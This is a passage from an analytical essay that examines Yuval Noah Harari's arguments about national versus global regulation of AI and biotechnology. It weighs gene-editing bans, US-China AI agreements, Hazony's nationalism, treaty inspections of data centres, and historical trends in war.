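Bans elsewhere have mostly held. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed 106 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited heritable gene editing, meaning changes that a child could pass on. Five of the 75 allowed exceptions, and no country expressly permitted it. In the United States, Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering a trial since 2015 through a provision in its annual spending laws. A House committee dropped the provision in 2019 and restored it within weeks, after He Jiankui's experiment had become notorious.

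Some pressure has appeared since then, though not from a Chinese programme. South African research guidelines published in 2024 seemed to contemplate heritable editing, and by late 2025 several American start-ups wanted to pursue it. The Wall Street Journal reported that one of them, Preventive, had raised $30 million and was looking at countries with looser laws, including the United Arab Emirates. A company looking for a permissive country is a different problem from rival states abandoning their bans. In 2025, three international gene and cell therapy organisations responded to the renewed interest by calling for a ten-year moratorium.

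The record counts against Harari's example but tests his reasoning only weakly, because breaking the bans has offered almost no advantage. Nobody knows how to engineer a super-human. Many genes influence intelligence, each only slightly, and a government that edited embryos today would wait about twenty years for the results. AI already offers profits and military uses, so restraint over embryos is weak evidence that governments will show restraint over AI.

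### Harm that starts abroad

National law is weakest against things done in other countries. Gao reports that after the Hugging Face breach, Brando Benifei, who had led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The Commission can question OpenAI because the company sells its products in Europe, but it has no such power over a criminal group or a foreign army. The AI Act also exempts military systems, so it would not cover Europe's own killer robots.

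Only an agreement between governments could cover such cases, and the existing ones between the United States and China are limited. In Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) gives the American version. The governments planned the next exchange for November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on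 military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A hotline could keep an accident from becoming a conflict, but it doesn't require either government to take steps to prevent accidents.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call to keep AI under human control. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the commitment from the same interview. In one, humans are involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major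 military operation" begins without a human, which would allow autonomous weapons once the operation had begun. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

All of these are political commitments, without inspections or penalties. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls also remained unresolved in Shenzhen. In the same week, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Export controls are the main way for one country to limit AI development in another without its consent. But Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy, as it tried to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind.

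The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, binds countries that ratify it, but it excludes national defence, and China took no part in drafting it. According to Uuk, the EU is seeking a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations but has so far failed to persuade Trump. European officials hope that the Democrats' victory in November's congressional elections will help.

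The Biological Weapons Convention, a nearly worldwide treaty that covers bioengineered weapons, came into force in 1975. It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous germ weapons programme for years after signing it. A binding agreement can therefore fail in the same way as a national ban if nobody can check whether other countries are keeping to it.

Harari is right that one nation's laws cannot protect it from what others build. This matters most for autonomous weapons, engineered pathogens and superintelligence, where a single failure abroad could harm everyone. But his claim that no nation can regulate these technologies alone is false if it means that national rules have no effect at home or that no country can make others follow its rules. Governments do face pressure to weaken their rules when other countries don't adopt them, but they have often resisted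 it.

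## Whether nationalism and globalism conflict

In the keynote, Harari answered leaders who say "My Country First!" by arguing that a government that cares about its own people has a reason to want rules abroad as well, if its own laws can't protect the country from what others build. He said nationalism is about loving your compatriots, not hating foreigners. He described globalism as "a commitment to some global rules", which he said does not require a world government, the end of national traditions or unlimited immigration.

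With these definitions, the argument is short:

1. A nationalist wants to keep compatriots safe.
2. In this century, nobody can do that without cooperating with foreigners.
3. Cooperation requires some global rules.
4. So a good nationalist must also be a globalist.

The definitions alone show that the two commitments can coexist. Justifying the word "must" takes more, because a government could accept the first step and reject the second. It might think its people would be safest if it won the AI race, with help from allies but no agreement with rivals. Whether that bet is reasonable depends on the payoffs, particularly on whether the race is a stag hunt.

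### Trump's patriots and globalists

Harari said that leaders "like the US president" saw an inherent contradiction between nationalism and globalism. Two days earlier, Donald Trump had told the Davos audience that "a nation's highest duty is to its own citizens," a statement Harari could have accepted.

The contradiction is much plainer in Trump's (2019) speech from the previous September, *Remarks at the United Nations General Assembly*: "The future does not belong to globalists. The future belongs to patriots." He said globalism had exerted a "religious pull" on past leaders and made them ignore their national interests. His main example was trade with China, which he blamed for the loss of 60,000 American factories.

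Harari and Trump used the word "globalist" differently. For Trump, a globalist is someone who neglects their own country, so no nationalist could be one. But he did not object to all international agreements. At Davos he praised his new trade deals with China, Mexico and Canada, stressed that the Chinese one had "very, very strong enforcement", and announced that the United States would join an international tree-planting initiative. Two years earlier at Davos, he had said that America First does not mean America alone, a line that appears in the full title of the World Economic Forum's *US President Donald Trump* (2018).

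Trump disliked general rules that bind everyone, such as those of the World Trade Organization, and preferred deals between a few governments. This preference matters less for AI than for trade or climate, because an agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most of the leading developers.

### Hazony's nationalism

The Israeli philosopher Yoram Hazony gave nationalists a theory in *The Virtue of Nationalism*, published in September 2018. Seven weeks later, Trump told a rally in Houston "I am a nationalist". A reviewer for the Hudson Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, thought the book was already affecting political debate. According to the Washington Examiner's *The book that launched a new conservative movement*, Vice President JD Vance is among the many members of Trump's administration whose thinking it has shaped.

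In *The Liberty of Nations*, an essay adapted from the book, Hazony (2018) treats nationalism as the theory that the world is governed best when independent nations govern themselves. He gives two main reasons. The first is that free institutions need loyalty between rulers and ruled, which nations can supply but multinational empires cannot. The second is that competing nations, like competing companies, try different ways of living and make discoveries that no central planner would.

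Hazony sees imperialism as the opposite of nationalism, and he counts the European Union as imperialist. He offers his readers a choice, quoted in the magazine Comment, between free nations and "an international government or regime that imposes its will on subject nations". Someone who loves their compatriots but wants the European Union to govern them could be a nationalist by Harari's definition but not by Hazony's.

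Harari's conclusion depends on his definitions, though perhaps less than it seems. *National Conservatism*, a 2022 statement of principles by Chamberlain, DeMuth and colleagues that Hazony helped draft, accepts trade treaties, defensive alliances and other common projects that respect their members' independence. It opposes "transferring the authority of elected governments" to supranational bodies. These principles would allow a pact under which Washington and Beijing each restrained their own AI companies, but not an international agency with the power to halt an American company's training run.

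Harari did not say which of these he wanted. He said that global rules would "only regulate the relations between nations", but he also wanted them to reduce global inequality and make sure that AI benefits Mexican textile workers. Such rules would affect much of domestic policy, and a follower of Hazony could reasonably suspect that there would be far more than "some global rules".

The best reply to Hazony comes from Quillette's *The Virtue of Nationalism* (2018), a review by a self-described internationalist. In Hazony's theory, families consent to form clans, clans form tribes and tribes form nations. The reviewer asks why free nations may not then consent to join a union. According to the review, Hazony answers that any such union will inevitably try to become a universal state. That prediction looks weak for a body with a single narrow job. The International Atomic Energy Agency has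 sent inspectors to nuclear plants for more than sixty years without becoming a world government.

Both writers also define nationalism in ways that separate it from the harm done in its name. Hazony classes Nazi Germany as an empire, and Harari says that hatred is not an essential part of nationalism. Anyone who judges nationalism by what nationalists have done will find both definitions too convenient.

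### Inspectors in the data centre

Two aims can be compatible in general and still conflict in a particular case. Suppose the United States and China agree not to train AI systems above a certain size. Because neither trusts the other, the treaty lets each inspect the other's data centres. Inspecting Chinese data centres would protect Americans, so an American nationalist would want it. But the same nationalist would want to keep Chinese inspectors out of American data centres, where they might learn how American models work, what the armed forces use them for, or where a saboteur should strike.

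The nationalist already agrees with Harari that nationalists should cooperate, and wants to know whether this treaty makes Americans safer. Harari's principle doesn't settle that question, which depends on how much the inspectors would see and how likely China would be to cheat without them.

Nationalists may support inspections in other countries while resisting treaties that bind their own. In his speech at the United Nations, Trump complained that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran "did not allow inspection of important sites", a charge that the deal's defenders dispute. In the same speech, he promised never to ratify the Arms Trade Treaty, saying it would threaten the liberties of American citizens.

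Still, governments have accepted foreign inspectors at home. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, Soviet inspectors kept watch outside a rocket plant in Utah while Americans did the same at a missile factory in Votkinsk. Ronald Reagan, who signed the treaty, was hardly a globalist in Trump's sense. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of secretly developing a banned missile and left the treaty in August 2019, a few weeks before Trump's speech.

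AI is harder to inspect than missiles because one data centre may serve hospitals, banks and an army on the same day. But inspectors may not need to see everything. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors could later check a sample of chips to see whether the fingerprints matched the training runs the owner had declared. This would reduce the conflict between security and secrecy without removing it, since each side would have to trust the chips.

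### The World Cup

Harari used the football World Cup as an example of nationalism and globalism coexisting. He said that anyone who likes the World Cup is "already a globalist." Fans are fiercely loyal to their national teams, he said, but France can't play Croatia unless both accept the same rules.

The World Cup example shows that loyalty and shared rules can coexist, but it makes cooperation on AI look much easier than it is. A team that wants to win the World Cup has to want the rules too, because there is no football without them. But a country can build powerful AI without anyone's agreement, and might like it best if its rivals obeyed the rules and it didn't.

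Football also has a referee, and thousands of spectators see the fouls. A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity, but nobody can see from outside what its computers are doing. A country that dislikes football's rules loses little by staying at home, and one that loses a match is only disappointed, but a country that fell behind in military AI might fear for its survival.

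The World Cup even has the kind of authority that Hazony rejects. FIFA, football's world governing body, can suspend a national association, and in February 2022 it banned Russian teams, including from the World Cup, within days of the invasion of Ukraine. No comparable body could force the Russian army to leave Ukraine.

Harari used football to illustrate globalism, though he said that agreeing on technology would be "much more difficult than football – but not impossible". Doping control is a closer parallel from sport, because doping is hidden and athletes who would rather stay clean may fear that their rivals are cheating. Sports bodies responded with independent laboratories and unannounced tests, which catch many cheats. But Russia ran a state doping scheme at the 2014 Winter Olympics, swapping samples through a hole in the laboratory wall, and the details came out largely because the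 laboratory's director fled and talked. An AI treaty might therefore need to protect whistleblowers as much as it needs inspectors.

### The escape from the jungle

Harari pointed to humanity's escape from the "jungle" of constant war as evidence that difficult cooperation can succeed. He said that war between countries such as France and Germany is now unimaginable, and that peace has come to mean "the implausibility of war". In support, he said that war kills fewer people than suicide and that most countries spend only about two per cent of GDP on defence.

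The comparison with suicide still holds. The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people killed themselves in 2021. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which counts deaths in wars and other organised violence, recorded about 310,000 in 2022, the worst year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994, and about 160,000 in 2024. These counts leave out deaths from hunger or disease caused by war. Some estimates that include such deaths put the toll of the two-year war in Ethiopia's Tigray region at several hundred thousand. In a bad year, the full toll of war could come much closer to that of suicide.

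The defence figure was about right in 2020 and is now somewhat low. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, military spending was 2.2% of world GDP in 2019 and 2.5% in 2024. Russia spent about 7% of its GDP in 2024 and Ukraine about 34%. In June 2025 NATO members agreed to aim for 3.5% of GDP on core defence by 2035, with another 1.5% for related spending such as infrastructure.

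Harari has since preferred to give military spending as a share of government budgets. In the Keio University X Dignity Center report of his 2025 talk, he says that rulers spent more than half their budgets on the military for most of history, but that the average fell to 6 or 7% in the early twenty-first century, compared with about 10% for healthcare. This is consistent with the older figure of 2% of GDP, which is about 6% of the budget if governments spend a third of GDP.

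Neither figure is much evidence of whether war has become implausible. A long peace can end suddenly, as it did in 1914, when the First World War began after Europe's great powers had gone more than forty years without fighting one another. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset examined wars between states since 1823 and calculated that the lull in large wars after 1945 would have to last at least another century before it stood out statistically from earlier ups and downs. Seventy-five years was therefore too short to rule out luck as the reason for the peace, though this does not prove that it was luck.

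Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 weakens Harari's claim without quite refuting it. He had named Russia as an exception to the rule that countries no longer dream of annexing their neighbours, and France and Germany are still at peace. But one large exception can change how nearby countries behave. Finland, which had stayed out of military alliances for decades, joined NATO in 2023 because a Russian attack no longer seemed implausible. The wars in Gaza and Sudan since 2023 test the claim less directly, because it was about countries conquering each other, and he had said at Davos that some parts of the world were still at war.

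In *Why the world isn't fair*, a GZERO podcast with Bremmer, Harari says of the war in Ukraine, "If Russia is allowed to win, that's the end of the global order." His reason is that the order's most basic rule was that no country may annex another just because it is stronger.

The reason the peace lasted also matters for AI. There is much more hope for rules on AI if shared rules kept the peace than if nuclear weapons or American power did. According to a sympathetic review of Hazony's book for the Hudson Institute, American military might makes the European Union possible.

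Harari's best reply is that Israel's peace agreements with Egypt and Jordan held after Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, a point he makes in *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump’s Core Delusion* (Klein and Harari, 2026), a New York Times podcast recorded that May. He says fear of the Israeli army can be only half the explanation, because Hamas attacked even though Israel was overwhelmingly stronger. He thinks it is better to have both a strong army and a peace agreement than only one. The comparison is suggestive, but Egypt is a state with territory and American aid to lose, so it may have been easier to deter than Hamas. Applied to AI, his advice would have a government seek an agreement while continuing its own research, which is hard to distinguish from racing unless the agreement limits that research.

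### Harari's later views

At Keio in March 2025, Harari was much gloomier than at Davos. He said he felt that the possibility of a global agreement on managing AI's risks had "evaporated" since the American election of November 2024. In Trump's idea of world order, he said, the weak should obey the strong and are to blame for any conflict if they refuse. He thought regulating AI would be impossible in such a world, because the losers of the AI competition would have to follow the winner.

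Yet he also said it was "not too late to build enough trust among humans to bring AI under control". These statements are compatible if the first is about what governments would sign in 2025 and the second is about what they might sign later. But he didn't explain how governments could get from one to the other. He called restoring trust the most urgent subject for research, but said that old lessons about it no longer worked now that people communicate through computers, and that he did not know how people could reach a consensus this way. "Evaporated" was also a little too strong, because Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about AI the following year, although that is still very far from global rules.

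In May 2026, Harari told Ezra Klein that the liberal order was "failing" but had not failed completely. His view of nationalism had not changed much, and he called it one of the most positive stories humans have invented. He said it makes people care about millions of strangers enough to pay taxes for their healthcare and sometimes risk their own lives for them. Hazony made nearly the same point about taxes and military service in his 2018 essay. Harari also compared nations to families, saying that people owe something to all of humanity but may owe more to their own.

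Klein asked Harari about Hazony's argument that liberalism corrodes the national and religious stories that hold societies together. Harari partly agreed, saying that liberals had concentrated on liberty and equality and forgotten fraternity, the third word of the French revolutionary motto, which he takes to mean the national community. He named Ukraine as a country where people are fighting for both national independence and liberal democracy. He did not accept that fraternity needs enemies, and he judged nationalist leaders by whether they unite their own people. By that standard, he called Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, "the worst enemy of Israeli nationalism".

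He also gave an argument for controlling AI that might persuade nationalists more than his World Cup example. He described AI systems as a wave of immigrants arriving at the speed of light, who will take jobs, change the culture and may be loyal only to the United States or China, and later to neither. He found it odd that some of the fiercest opponents of human immigration want to force other countries to open their borders to AI.

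This argument doesn't depend on anyone caring about foreigners. It leads first to a national ban on treating AI systems as legal persons that could own bank accounts or run companies. But Harari noted that a small, rich country such as Qatar might welcome millions of AI-run companies, which would then do business all over the world, and he asked what a country with a ban could do about them. It could refuse to deal with them, as countries already refuse to deal with some foreign banks. But it would first have to find out which companies had no humans in charge, and it would probably need Qatar's help to do that.
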